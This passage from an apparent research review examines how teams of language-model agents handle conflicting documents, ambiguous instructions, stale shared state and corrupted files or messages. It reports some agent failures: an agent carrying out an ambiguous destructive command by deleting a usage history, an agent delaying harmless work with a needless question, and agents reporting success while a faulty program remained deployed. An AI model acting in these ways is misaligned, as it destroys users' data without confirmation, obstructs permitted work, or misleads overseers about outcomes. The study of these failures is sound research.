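No published work appears to have retested the full MADAM-RAG team with 2026 models. He et al. used RAMDocs with newer models, but to remove contradictory claims rather than to answer questions. The scores in the table above may therefore be a poor guide to how well current models would do, alone or in a team.

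*X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) kept one agent per document but dropped the debate and replaced the aggregator with fixed rules. Each agent extracts an answer from a Chinese or English document, and the software groups matching answers. It returns the answer if there is one group, lists the conflicting answers if there are several, and abstains if there are none. On 300 questions derived from RAMDocs, the system gave the right answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the better of two single-call methods.

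However, a program with no language model scored 100%, because the documents used set phrases such as "the answer is". When the researchers rewrote the documents without these phrases and tested 100 questions, their system's score fell to 30%, while the better single-call method reached 68%. The grouping rules still worked perfectly when the researchers supplied the correct answer from each document, so the errors came from the agents' reading. When a team splits up the documents, each agent has to understand its own without help from the others. The study used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might read the documents better.

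Real web pages would make a harder test than swapped names. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (2026) collects 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 retrieved paragraphs each, and 57.2% of the questions have explicit contradictions. Models have to group the answers and explain the reasons behind them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had substantial performance gaps, but the benchmark tested single models, not teams.

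### Weighing arguments in a graph

Another approach, *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), weighs the reasons for and against a claim instead of counting the agents that accept it. Several small models write short arguments that support or attack the claim, and a second layer of arguments can support or attack the first. The software merges the arguments into one tree, and GPT-4o-mini gives each argument a score between 0 and 1.

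A fixed formula then works from the outer arguments towards the claim. Supporting arguments with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on combine to S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and attacking arguments combine in the same way to A. If the claim starts with a score of b, its final strength is

b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is greater than A, and b − b(A − S) otherwise

and the software accepts the claim at 0.5 or above. Take the claim that Banco Norte is above its recovery trigger, starting at 0.5. Supporting arguments of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 0.8. One attacking argument of 0.9 brings the claim down to 0.45, so the software rejects it. A reader can see exactly which argument decided the result, which is difficult after an ordinary debate.

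Repetition can still raise a claim's score. If another agent restates the 0.6 argument in different words, the combined support rises to 0.92 and the claim's score to 0.51, so the software now accepts the claim. MArgE has an option to merge arguments with similar meanings, which should prevent this, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Ng and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 true and false claims. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

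| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o-mini also scores the claim | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

Letting GPT-4o-mini score the claim itself made the largest difference of the settings Ng and colleagues varied, adding about 13 points on average. With that setting, the arguments improved on GPT-4o-mini's own answers for two datasets but made them worse for medicine. MArgE's accuracy also varied less than that of debates in which one model defended the truth and another opposed it. When Llama and Phi debated common misconceptions, accuracy ranged from 59% to 84% depending on which model took which role.

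The models wrote these arguments from memory, so the results do not show how well MArgE handles conflicting documents. Its true-or-false verdict also suits contradictory claims better than ambiguous ones. For example, "Michael Jordan was born in 1956" is true of one man with that name but not another, and a single score between 0 and 1 cannot express this.

### Ambiguous instructions

A user can often resolve an ambiguity in a few words if the system asks. Suppose Banco Norte's supervisor tells a team to "check whether that buffer is sufficient". An agent can ask which buffer the supervisor means, silently choose one, or answer for each possible buffer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes giving several answers in one reply and stating the interpretation behind each, which saves the user a further exchange. Giving several answers suits a written review better than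 an action the agent cannot undo.

Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Beyond Single Models*, tested whether debate helps agents notice that they should ask the user for clarification. They took instructions about coloured blocks and bowls on a table and made them vague by replacing "two red blocks" with "a few red blocks", or "on the yellow bowl" with "near the yellow bowl". A leader either declared the instruction clear or proposed a question for the user. Two followers, each a different model, agreed or objected, and the leader could revise its proposal over up to five rounds.

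| Leader | Spotted the ambiguity alone | Spotted it after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.0% | 48.3% |

Debate helped the two weaker models but hurt Gemma, the strongest, which did better alone than any of the teams. The improvement in debates led by Mistral may have come largely from having Gemma as a follower. A third of the debates led by Gemma ended without agreement, which could explain much of its drop in performance if the researchers counted those debates as failures.

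Davila and colleagues scored teams only on ambiguous instructions, so a team that asked for clarification of every instruction would have scored 100%. Some of the questions they rewarded would annoy a user, such as asking what "crimson" refers to when the table holds only red, yellow and green blocks. A fair test would include clear instructions and count needless questions as errors.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) found that single agents sometimes failed to ask for clarification when they needed it and sometimes asked unnecessarily. Some carried out ambiguous destructive commands literally. Others happened to choose the safer meaning without noticing the ambiguity, described in the paper as "safety-by-luck". In one case, Claude Opus was told to "clear each one up" for three items. It deleted a usage history, then asked about the other two only because it could not find them. In another case, it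 delayed a harmless action by asking a question it didn't need to ask.

Models also tend to settle on one reading in conversation. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), three models answered questions about ambiguous social situations, and only 9 of their 72 replies preserved the uncertainty. But this depends on the setting. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) describes a block-building task in which a model asked what "the previous one" referred to and offered both possible readings. People seldom asked about such ambiguities directly, and unresolved ones led to questions later in the task.

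No experiment seems to have measured how often agents in a team silently interpret the same instruction differently. The likely effects depend on the architecture. If three of five agents take "that buffer" to mean capital and two take it to mean liquidity, a vote returns the capital answer and discards two sound answers about liquidity. In a debate, the two may switch to the majority's reading without anyone consulting the supervisor. In a hierarchy, the specialists may answer different questions, and the coordinator may then combine their findings as if they concerned the same buffer.

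A developer can reduce this risk by having an agent check the instruction before the coordinator divides the work. *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (2025) proposes separate agents that look for missing details and multiple meanings in a question. The developer can also require every agent to state how it interpreted the instruction along with its answer, so the coordinator can tell differing interpretations from disagreements about facts. Specialists also need a way to pass questions back to the user, since some ambiguities appear only once work begins.

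## How does information go stale between agents, and do they notice?

An agent reviewing Banco Norte can end up with an old capital ratio in three ways. The source may be out of date, for example if nobody has entered this year's figure in the bank's database. A colleague may have corrected the figure after the agent read it, so the agent's context still holds the old one. Or the agent may load an old note from long-term memory, which keeps facts between sessions.

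Each of these needs a different fix. Reading the database again replaces an old observation, but it returns the same wrong figure if the database itself is out of date. Old memories are hard to correct because someone reporting the event that makes a memory false may not mention what it changes. For example, a user who reports that Banco Norte has sold new shares is unlikely to add that last spring's capital ratio no longer holds.

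### What can change while an agent thinks

Suppose agent A has to carry out a plan that agent B can edit:

| Time | Event | A's copy | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A reads the plan and starts to reason | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| 20 s | B corrects the plan | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| 60 s | A acts | Version 1 | Version 2 |

Agent A's copy of the plan was right for 20 seconds and wrong for the next 40, although neither agent made a mistake in its own work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute such failures to a difference in speed, since reading a file takes milliseconds but a model may reason for seconds or minutes before acting on what it read. If other agents edit the plan at random, once every five minutes on average, the chance of an edit is about 0.03% within a tenth of a second and 18% within a minute. With four times as many edits, the chance within a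 minute rises to 55%. Messages have the same weakness, because an agent can start on a plan before another agent's correction reaches it.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that old observations also stay in an agent's history because adding only to the end of the context saves computing time, since earlier work on the unchanged text can be reused. Agent A will therefore treat version 1 of the plan as current until the software makes it reread the plan or sends it a message about the change.

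Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of its program. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, geo, that would later take a small share of the traffic. A listed the services before the trial copy existed. At 4.5 seconds B looked up geo's program version, and at 6.1 seconds it built the trial copy with that version. At 8.2 seconds A repaired geo and two other services.

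Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty program. A's closing check listed the copy, but A judged it to be outside the task. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the sound version. Reading again before acting would not have helped B, because geo still had the faulty program when B built the copy, and B's information went out of date two seconds later.

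It is unclear how often stale information causes failures in practice. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed team runs and, as cited by Yang and colleagues, attributed 36.9% of failures to misalignment between agents. Yang and colleagues trace this category to stale reads and inconsistent state, but it is broader than that. A narrower category in the same work, covering agents that lose part of their conversation history and go back to an earlier state, occurred at a rate of only 2.8%, according to *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026).

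### Do agents notice that a file has changed?

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) used 40 questions from HotpotQA, a question set in which each answer depends on facts from several documents. The test software put the documents in a folder and altered at least one sentence that the answer depended on, for example by changing a date or a name. As soon as the agent read the altered sentence, the software restored the original. The agent passed if its final answer matched the restored text.

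The researchers compared four conditions:

- **No help.** The agent received no sign that the file had changed.
- **Alert.** The software added a line to the next tool result saying that the file had changed.
- **Comparison tool.** The agent could call a tool that showed the old and new text, and the software blocked its answer until it had done so.
- **Concord.** This system, which the researchers built, keeps track of which file each passage in the context came from. After a small change it replaces the passage in the context. After a larger one it removes the passage and makes the agent read the file again.

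The agents also worked on files that never changed. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40 and the total number of tokens, the text fragments that providers count to measure usage.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Comparison tool | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
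| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| File never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

Without the alert, the agents answered 59 of 120 questions correctly, and their wrong answers often repeated the altered name or number. With the alert, they answered 80 correctly. The gain may have been limited because agents did not always reread a file after the alert. GLM answered correctly in 17 of the 18 runs in which it did so, but in only 6 of the 22 in which it did not. In 14 of those 22 runs, the alert came late, when the agent was already trying to answer. GLM chose when to reread, so the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty.

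Even the scores without help may be too favourable. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, so a model may remember the original fact from training, and in this test the original fact is the right answer. An agent working from an internal plan has no such memory.

Concord's perfect score also calls for some caution, as Liu and colleagues say. Their software watched the same channel it used to restore the files, so it could not miss a change, and they tested only local files. The token count probably understates the computation needed, because replacing an early passage forces the model to reprocess everything after it.

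Each run had a single agent, but the software that restored the file had the same effect as a colleague's edit would in a team. Concord corrects what an agent has read, but not the summaries, plans or decisions the agent based on it. So if agent A has already sent the old capital ratio to a coordinator, the coordinator still has the wrong figure after A's context is corrected.

### Memories that a later event makes false

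Software can at least compare a file's old text with the new, but *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that become false only by implication. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Nothing in the later message concerns cycling, but an assistant should no longer suggest cycling to work that week. In simpler cases, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland.

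The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios with the help of language models, had experts check them, and hid the two statements in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They then asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, the questions were roughly these:

- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user rides every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan for the bike?
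- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

A model passes the first test by recognising that the memory is outdated, the second by rejecting a false premise, and the third by applying the new information without being prompted. A model judge scored the replies and agreed with human readers 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, averaged over the simpler cases and those like the broken leg.

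| System | Recognises the change | Rejects the false premise | Applies the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

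Models that recognised a change did not always act on it. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 59% of the changes but applied only 31%. Models had the most trouble with questions that contained a false premise. In the simpler cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the changes when asked directly, but accepted the false premise 70% of the time when the question contained one. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

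Some of the harder scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the researchers expect the assistant to conclude that the user no longer lives there. But the user might be on holiday, so it would be sensible for the assistant to ask whether they had moved.

Failed retrieval explains only some of the wrong answers. LightMem, a system that stores and retrieves memories for a model, retrieved the newer statement for 77.5% of the questions with a false premise, but 99% of the replies in those cases were still wrong. The errors began when LightMem saved the newer statement. The old statement was among the newer one's three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Without an update, both versions stayed in memory with nothing to show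 which was current.

Chao and colleagues designed CUPMEM to reassess older entries when new information arrives. A model looks for entries that the new information might affect, including those on related subjects, and marks each one as valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. When a question comes, only valid entries count as current facts, and the software blocks a premise that depends on an outdated one.

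The CUPMEM memory system raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by helping it recognise changes and resist false premises. The model still applied only 37.5% of the changes, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system, and the gap between recognising a change and applying it grew from 13.5 points to 52.5. The same researchers designed the test and the method, so the method needs to be tested on conversations from other sources.

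STALE tests one assistant talking to one user, but teams of agents often share a memory, so one agent may load a note that another saved months earlier. A coordinator can also pass on a false premise in an instruction, such as "since Banco Norte is above its recovery trigger, write the short version of the report". If agents treat a coordinator as the models in STALE treated a user, even a specialist with newer figures may well write the short version.

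### How agents overwrite each other's work

An agent that writes from an old copy can also overwrite another agent's work, which database engineers call a lost update. Suppose agents A and B both read version 7 of a spreadsheet on Banco Norte. A corrects the capital ratio and saves version 8. B, still working from version 7, updates the liquidity figures and saves the whole sheet as version 9. B's sheet contains the old capital ratio, so A's correction disappears, and neither agent receives an error.

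*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a paper on coordinating agents that share text, reports that four agents writing to one shared entry silently overwrote each other in 20 of 20 trials. The software kept whatever arrived last, so the result follows from that rule and does not show how often agents collide in real projects. In a longer test with the same rule, four agents each made ten contributions, and 10 of the 40 survived, one per round.

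### Four remedies for an old copy

Developers can deal with A's outdated plan in several ways:

| Remedy | What happens in the example | Extra work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | A reads the plan again at 60 s, before acting | One more read and model call | B edits the plan after that |
| Version check | The software rejects A's work because the plan is now version 2 | A redoes the work | A used information that the software did not log |
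| Change notice | The software tells A about B's edit, and A repairs what it affects | A redoes the affected part | A misjudges the notice |
| Step limit | A must refresh its copy after a set number of steps | Refreshes of unchanged files | A spends a minute on a single step |

In the HotpotQA test, re-reading worked well when GLM did it. An agent's information can still go stale afterwards, because agent B can edit the plan again while the first agent is reasoning about what it read. The software also has to require re-reading, since agents that see an alert often carry on without doing it.

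S-Bus is based on **version checks**. It logs the version of every shared entry that an agent reads. When the agent saves its work, S-Bus compares those versions with the current ones and rejects the work if any has changed. In Khan's example, two agents read that a project uses the PostgreSQL database, and a third then switches it to SQLite. The check forces the first two agents to read the new setting and write their parts again. Without it, they would save work for the wrong database and nobody would see an error.

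Khan tested version checks on teams of four agents planning data pipelines. Each agent designed one component and read the designs of the other three. Without version checks, 590 of 639 saved pieces of work relied on an outdated version of another component, compared with none of 638 when the checks were on. Each run with checks had about 15 rejections for 16 accepted pieces, so the agents tried to save roughly twice as often and perhaps wrote nearly twice as much. In the test where only 10 of 40 contributions survived without version checks, adding them preserved all 40 but raised the median run time from 38 to 131 seconds.

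Khan did not measure whether the pipeline designs got better. In a separate test of 600 runs, each agent again wrote its own part, and a model judge found every result coherent with or without the checks. When four agents wrote to a single shared document, the judge found contradictions in all of the documents with checks and in 85.6% of those without. The checks had preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other, while overwriting had removed some contributions from the documents without checks.

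Newer information did not always help in these single-document tasks either. In another test, the judge found 40.6% of results corrupted when all four agents kept reading the latest text, and 29.1% when one agent worked from an old copy. According to Khan, agents with the same fresh text all propose the same fix, while the agent with the old copy works on something else. This effect is specific to four agents working on one document and is hardly a reason to prefer old copies.

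A version check can cover only the reads that the software can detect. In Khan's main set of coding tasks, 73.9% of agents' references to shared entries had no matching read that the software could detect at that step. A log kept for the whole session covered 99.8% of the references that agents reported. But agents often named entries they had not used, and Khan puts the coverage of genuine reads below 70%. Khan also provides machine-checked proofs that the method never accepts work based on an outdated read in its log. The proofs apply to an abstract model, and only tests connect that model to the actual program.

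Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, sends agents **change notices**. In the example, the software records B's edit at 20 seconds, but A is in the middle of a model call and receives the notice only with the result of its next tool call, after it has already acted. A then judges whether the edit matters and repairs only what depends on it. If actions took effect in the wrong order, the software reverses them, using an undo procedure that each tool prepares in advance, and applies them again. A payment or an email has no undo procedure, so the software holds it back until the agents ahead in the order have finished.

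CoAgent ranks the agents at the start and sends notices of changes only from earlier agents to later ones. Without this order, agents could notify each other forever. For example, if one agent sets x to half of y and another sets y to half of x, each change makes the other agent's value outdated, so both keep halving. With the ranking, the final state should match what the agents would have produced by working one after another in that order.

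Lyu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on ten pairs of office and cluster-repair tasks they had designed to collide, running each method ten times. They compared notices with locks, which keep other agents away from a file until the agent using it has finished, and with a strict version check that makes an agent restart its whole task. The table gives speed and tokens relative to running the two agents one after the other.

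| Method | Speed | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about 1× | 13% of runs correct |
| Locks | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Check and restart | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| Change notices | 1.4× | 1.15× | about 5% less often correct than one after the other |

Locks saved almost no time because the agents read widely at the start and then blocked each other. In a deadlock, each agent waits for a file that the other holds, and the software has to cancel one agent's work. The cluster task with the trial copy took 32.8 seconds with change notices, 53.1 with locks and 63.7 with restarts, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after the other. After the notice, agent B changed only the program version of its trial copy.

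Lyu and colleagues also sketch a proof that the final state always matches the chosen order. The proof assumes that each agent would succeed alone, that all actions go through tools whose reads and writes are known, and that agents judge every notice correctly. The last assumption does not always hold, because in 5 of the 100 runs with notices, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered.

That error rate is much lower than in the HotpotQA test, where a third of the answers were still wrong after an alert. One likely reason is that CoAgent's notices give the new value, while the alerts gave only the file name. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison cannot confirm that explanation.

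Parakhin's design borrows from the way processors keep their local copies of memory consistent. Each agent keeps a copy of a shared document. When one agent saves a change, a central service marks the other copies as invalid, and an agent fetches the new version only when it next needs the document. A step limit, K, is meant to cap the number of steps for which an agent can work from an old copy.

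Parakhin's main claim concerns cost. Sending a document to n agents at each of S steps uses far more tokens than sending it only after a change. If agents edit the document W times, the design saves at least

1 − (n + W) ÷ S

of those tokens. With four agents, 40 steps and two edits, the saving is at least 85%. In simulations it was 95%, and with about 20 edits it was still 84%. No language model took part in these simulations, which only counted the tokens that agents would have used. The comparison is also with the most wasteful arrangement. A team whose agents already fetch documents only when they need them would save much less.

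The evidence for the limit itself is weaker. Parakhin reports that a program checked about 2,400 possible states of a system with three agents and a three-step limit, and found no violation. But the printed rules let an agent reread its old copy indefinitely, and the formula for the limit subtracts a version number from a count of steps, so five reads in a row would break the limit. The check must have included some further restriction, because otherwise the number of states would be infinite.

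A limit in steps would not have helped agent A, since A spent the whole minute on one step. Setting K to zero makes an agent check its copy at every access, which, according to Parakhin, gives up the token savings. Limits in seconds can expire too early. Parakhin's service lets an agent reserve a document for editing for 30 seconds by default. On slow servers, where replies could take more than 20 seconds, the reservation sometimes ran out before the model had finished, and the service discarded a valid edit.

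### An up-to-date copy of an out-of-date source

All four remedies compare an agent's copy with the source, so none of them can detect that the source is wrong. Liu and colleagues define an observation as stale if it differs from what the agent would get by reading the same source now. By that definition, last year's capital ratio is fresh as long as the database still contains it. Re-reading returns the same figure, the version numbers match, and no notice goes out because nobody has edited the database.

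In the last step of the HotpotQA test, the software restored the altered sentence. Without that step, Concord would have treated the altered sentence as current, and the agent would have answered from it with no warning.

To notice that a source is out of date, a team of agents needs to know the date a figure applies to and roughly how often it should change. If a bank reports its capital ratio every quarter, there should be a newer ratio than last year's, so an agent that sees the date can look for a later filing or ask for one. The date of the last edit is a poor substitute, because correcting a spelling mistake in the 2024 filing gives the file a new edit date and version number without making the capital ratio any more recent.

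## How far does one corrupted file or message spread through a team?

A wrong figure does more harm the further it spreads. Suppose software copies Banco Norte's capital ratio from the wrong column, and an analyst agent receives 9.6% instead of 10.8%. The analyst might pass the figure to a coordinator, which then bases the rating on it. Or the analyst might notice that the figure does not fit the rest of the table and extract it again, so the team gives the right rating but takes longer. Researchers who compare only final ratings would miss that extra work, and they could not tell where the error behind a wrong rating began.

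Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared whole runs of a multi-agent system. They chose 32 tasks with an attached spreadsheet, document, image or audio file from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. At each step, a coordinator picked the next agent from a set of specialists in tables, documents, images, audio, computation, fact-checking and writing the final answer. The specialists left their results in a shared workspace for the others to read.

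The researchers ran each task with a clean attachment and with a damaged one, and collected 614 pairs of runs using GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B. They damaged the text or table that software had extracted from the file, rather than the file itself, because extraction errors are more common than faulty originals. They swapped columns, changed numbers, removed sections, put watermarks on images and added background noise to recordings.

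### Measuring a change of course

The software logs each run as a list of events, such as which agent the coordinator chose, which tool that agent called and whether the call succeeded. It leaves out the wording, so two runs that take the same steps in different words have identical logs. The distance between two runs is

d = fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one log into the other ÷ length of the longer log

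A distance of 0 means that both runs took the same steps, and a distance of 1 means that no step lines up.

In an example from the paper, a team has to find the division with the highest revenue growth. The software misreads some merged header cells, so the analyst computes growth from the wrong columns and gets impossible figures. The team then tries other settings and other readings of the table, and the run grows from three steps to nine. The logs might look like this:

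```
Clean:      parse → compute → answer
Perturbed:  parse → compute → parse again → check → parse again
            → compute → compare → compute → answer
```

The three original steps remain in their original order, so the difference is six insertions and d = 6/9, or 0.67. If the team had also replaced one of those three steps, d would be 7/9, or 0.78.

Two clean runs can also differ, so Mazhar and colleagues repeated the clean runs five times on 20 of the tasks. The distance between repeats had a median of 0 and a mean of 0.05, so most large changes in the steps came from the corruption. This control covers only the steps, so chance may still explain some of the changed answers.

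| Steps | Answer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Changed | 15.3% |
| Changed | Same | 40.3% |
| Changed | Changed | 39.9% |
| Same | Same | 4.5% |

Overall, the answer changed in 55.2% of runs. In more than a quarter of those, the team took the same steps as in the clean run, so a monitor that checks for failed tools or unusually long runs would have raised no alarm. In one such case, the researchers put a watermark on an image of fractions. The planner, the image analyst and the writer worked in their usual order, but the final list was missing several of them.

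These shares pool the three models, although the paper presents its main analysis as covering GPT-5-mini. The steps changed but the answer stayed the same in 48.6% of runs for GPT-5-mini, 35.4% for Llama and 38.3% for Qwen, so the 40.3% figure must be pooled.

### What "recovery" means and what it costs

Mazhar and colleagues call a run on a damaged file "recovered" if its steps differ from those of the clean run but its answer is the same, whether or not that answer is correct. A run that repeats the clean run's wrong answer therefore counts as recovered, and a run that reaches the right answer after the clean run got it wrong counts as corrupted.

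Runs with silent errors used a median of 1.0 times the tokens of the clean run. Recovered runs used a median of 1.5 times, and the middle half of them ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. When both the steps and the answer changed, runs that stopped early used 0.71 times the clean amount, and runs that carried on longer used 2.1 times.

Token use also suggests that many of the recovered answers were wrong. Only 16.3% of the runs that used more than twice as many tokens as the clean run gave a correct answer. A quarter of the recovered runs, or about 10% of all runs, used at least about 2.5 times as many. If all of those were correct, runs that used more than twice as many tokens would make up over 60% of the total, which the other medians make very unlikely. Unless the figures describe different sets of runs, teams must often have used the extra tokens to reach a wrong answer that they had also given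 on the clean file.

Some kinds of damage were expensive and hard to overcome. With GPT-5-mini, encoding errors in documents raised the median cost to 2.4 times that of clean runs, and 23.3% of the affected runs matched the clean answer. Watermarks raised it to 2.1 times, and only 7.0% matched. Runs that cost less than 1.2 times the clean amount were no safer, and 76.2% of them gave incorrect answers. A spending limit would therefore stop some useful second attempts and let silent errors through.

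The point where a run goes off course is a clue to the type of fault. When columns are misaligned or the text is unreadable, the steps tend to change in the first tenth of the run. An altered number can pass through extraction unnoticed and cause trouble only when an agent does arithmetic with it. Unlike faults in other files, a failed transcription of a recording often ended the run.

Mazhar and colleagues argue that checking the headers and the plausibility of values when the team receives the table would have stopped the revenue error at once, but they did not test this. Such a check would not catch the 9.6% from the wrong column, because that value is plausible. They also used only one team design, so they cannot say whether another would have contained the damage better.

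### Losing or changing one message

*When Messages Go Wrong* does compare arrangements. Its researchers left the files alone and interfered with messages between agents in three small teams:

```
Sequential:    planner → worker → verifier → decision agent

Flat:          planner → worker → verifier → decision agent
                           └───────────────→ decision agent

Hierarchical:  supervisor → worker → supervisor
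```

In the sequential team, the worker gathers evidence, a verifier checks it and a decision agent gives the result. The flat team is the same except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the decision agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gives the task to a worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides. Unlike the hierarchies described earlier, this one has only one worker and one route back to the supervisor.

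The study consisted of more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including shopping and administration on simulated websites, questions about a copy of Reddit, software repairs and office work. The teams used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B. The main experiment tested six faults. In one, the request to the worker was lost. In the other five, the evidence the worker handed over was lost, late, incomplete, altered or replaced by an older message. The researchers confirmed that the fault took effect in 15,882 runs and excluded 318 in which it did not.

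About 80% of the faulted runs failed. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of its runs, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%.

In some tasks, a run succeeded only if the answer was correct and rested on the evidence that the worker should have delivered. In one Reddit task, the message reached the verifier without three required fields. The verifier accepted it and the team gave the expected answer, but the run counted as a failure. This strict standard suits a bank supervisor who must be able to justify a rating, but the failure rates overstate the harm for a user who only wants the answer.

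A failure was silent if the team carried on after the fault without rejecting the message or stopping. Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, about two-thirds of all failures, 20.7% were silent. The share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Older message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
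| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or late | 0% |

When a message fails to arrive, the next agent has nothing to work on, and the software can detect that it is waiting. An incomplete message still looks normal, so an agent that receives a capital ratio without its caveat has no sign that anything is missing.

### Why the extra path helped

The flat team did better than the sequential team almost entirely because of the last handoff. The researchers ran the same tasks with faults at three stages: the request to the worker, the observation that a tool returns, and the handover of evidence. The table shows the flat team's lead in percentage points.

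| Fault | Flat team's lead |
|---|---|
| Request lost | within 0.5 |
| Observation lost | within 0.7 |
| Observation altered | within 0.3 |
| Evidence lost | 66.5 |
| Evidence altered | 42.3 |

The extra path runs directly from the worker to the decision agent, so the evidence can still arrive if the copy sent through the verifier is lost. The path doesn't help if the fault occurs before the evidence reaches the worker, because the worker then has no sound evidence to send by either route. It also helps less when evidence is altered than when it is lost, probably because an altered copy leaves the decision agent with two versions to choose between.

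The headline result therefore depends on which faults were chosen. Five of the six faults in the main experiment occurred at the handover, the one place where the flat team had a spare route. If the five faults in the table above were equally common, the flat team's average lead would be about 22 points instead of 50. A developer whose tools often return bad data would gain very little from the spare route.

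A spare copy did not always help, even at the handover. On the software repair tasks, the flat team succeeded in at least 78.9% of matched runs with every model when the verifier's copy of the evidence was lost. When that copy arrived incomplete, every run failed, although the decision agent still received the full version directly. An incomplete message was therefore worse than none, at least under a scoring rule that expects the team to reject incomplete evidence. Altered evidence caused only 3.1% of the flat team's runs on these tasks to fail. On the shopping tasks, altered evidence did more harm than incomplete evidence, with failures in 99.6% of runs compared with 53.0%, so the ranking of these faults depends on the task.

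A team with only one path can also recover if it has a reason to look again. On the website administration tasks, the worker reads tables in a loop. In 110 runs, a sequential or hierarchical team using DeepSeek lost an observation. The worker later received another table in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. When the evidence was lost at the handover instead, the worker had already finished browsing, no further tool calls followed and all 110 runs failed.

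Changing the model helped much less than changing the team's arrangement. Across 1,408 faulted cases that the researchers could match in every combination, switching to the flat team fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, while switching to another model fixed between 0.2% and 4.5%. When messages are lost, changing the model should have little effect because no model can use evidence that never arrives.

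The choice of model mattered more when evidence was still available. With the fault present, the flat team failed on 36.8% to 61.6% of the tasks it had solved without the fault, depending on the model. The other two teams failed on about 97% of theirs with every model. All three models were fairly small or inexpensive, and a stronger one might notice missing fields more often, so the range of 0.2% to 4.5% is not a general limit.

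The extra path barely reduced silent failures. In the group with complete records, they occurred in 17.6% of the sequential team's runs and 16.6% of the flat team's. Because the flat team had far fewer visible failures, silent ones made up about half of its failures.

### A faulty agent is a different problem

In an older experiment, hierarchical teams withstood faulty agents best. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested six existing team designs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long superseded. The researchers made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging which of two texts was better.

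Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger falls for hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of adding errors) but still ranks them as the most robust.

In this experiment, a flat team is a group of agents that talk back and forth, and a hierarchy has several agents working on the same question below a final judge or critic. In one of the hierarchies, two debaters argue and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the judge can still read the other's answer. In a linear team, one agent writes the code and passes it on, so if that agent is faulty, the next agent sees only the faulty version. The researchers attribute the hierarchies' resilience to the top agent receiving several versions of an answer.

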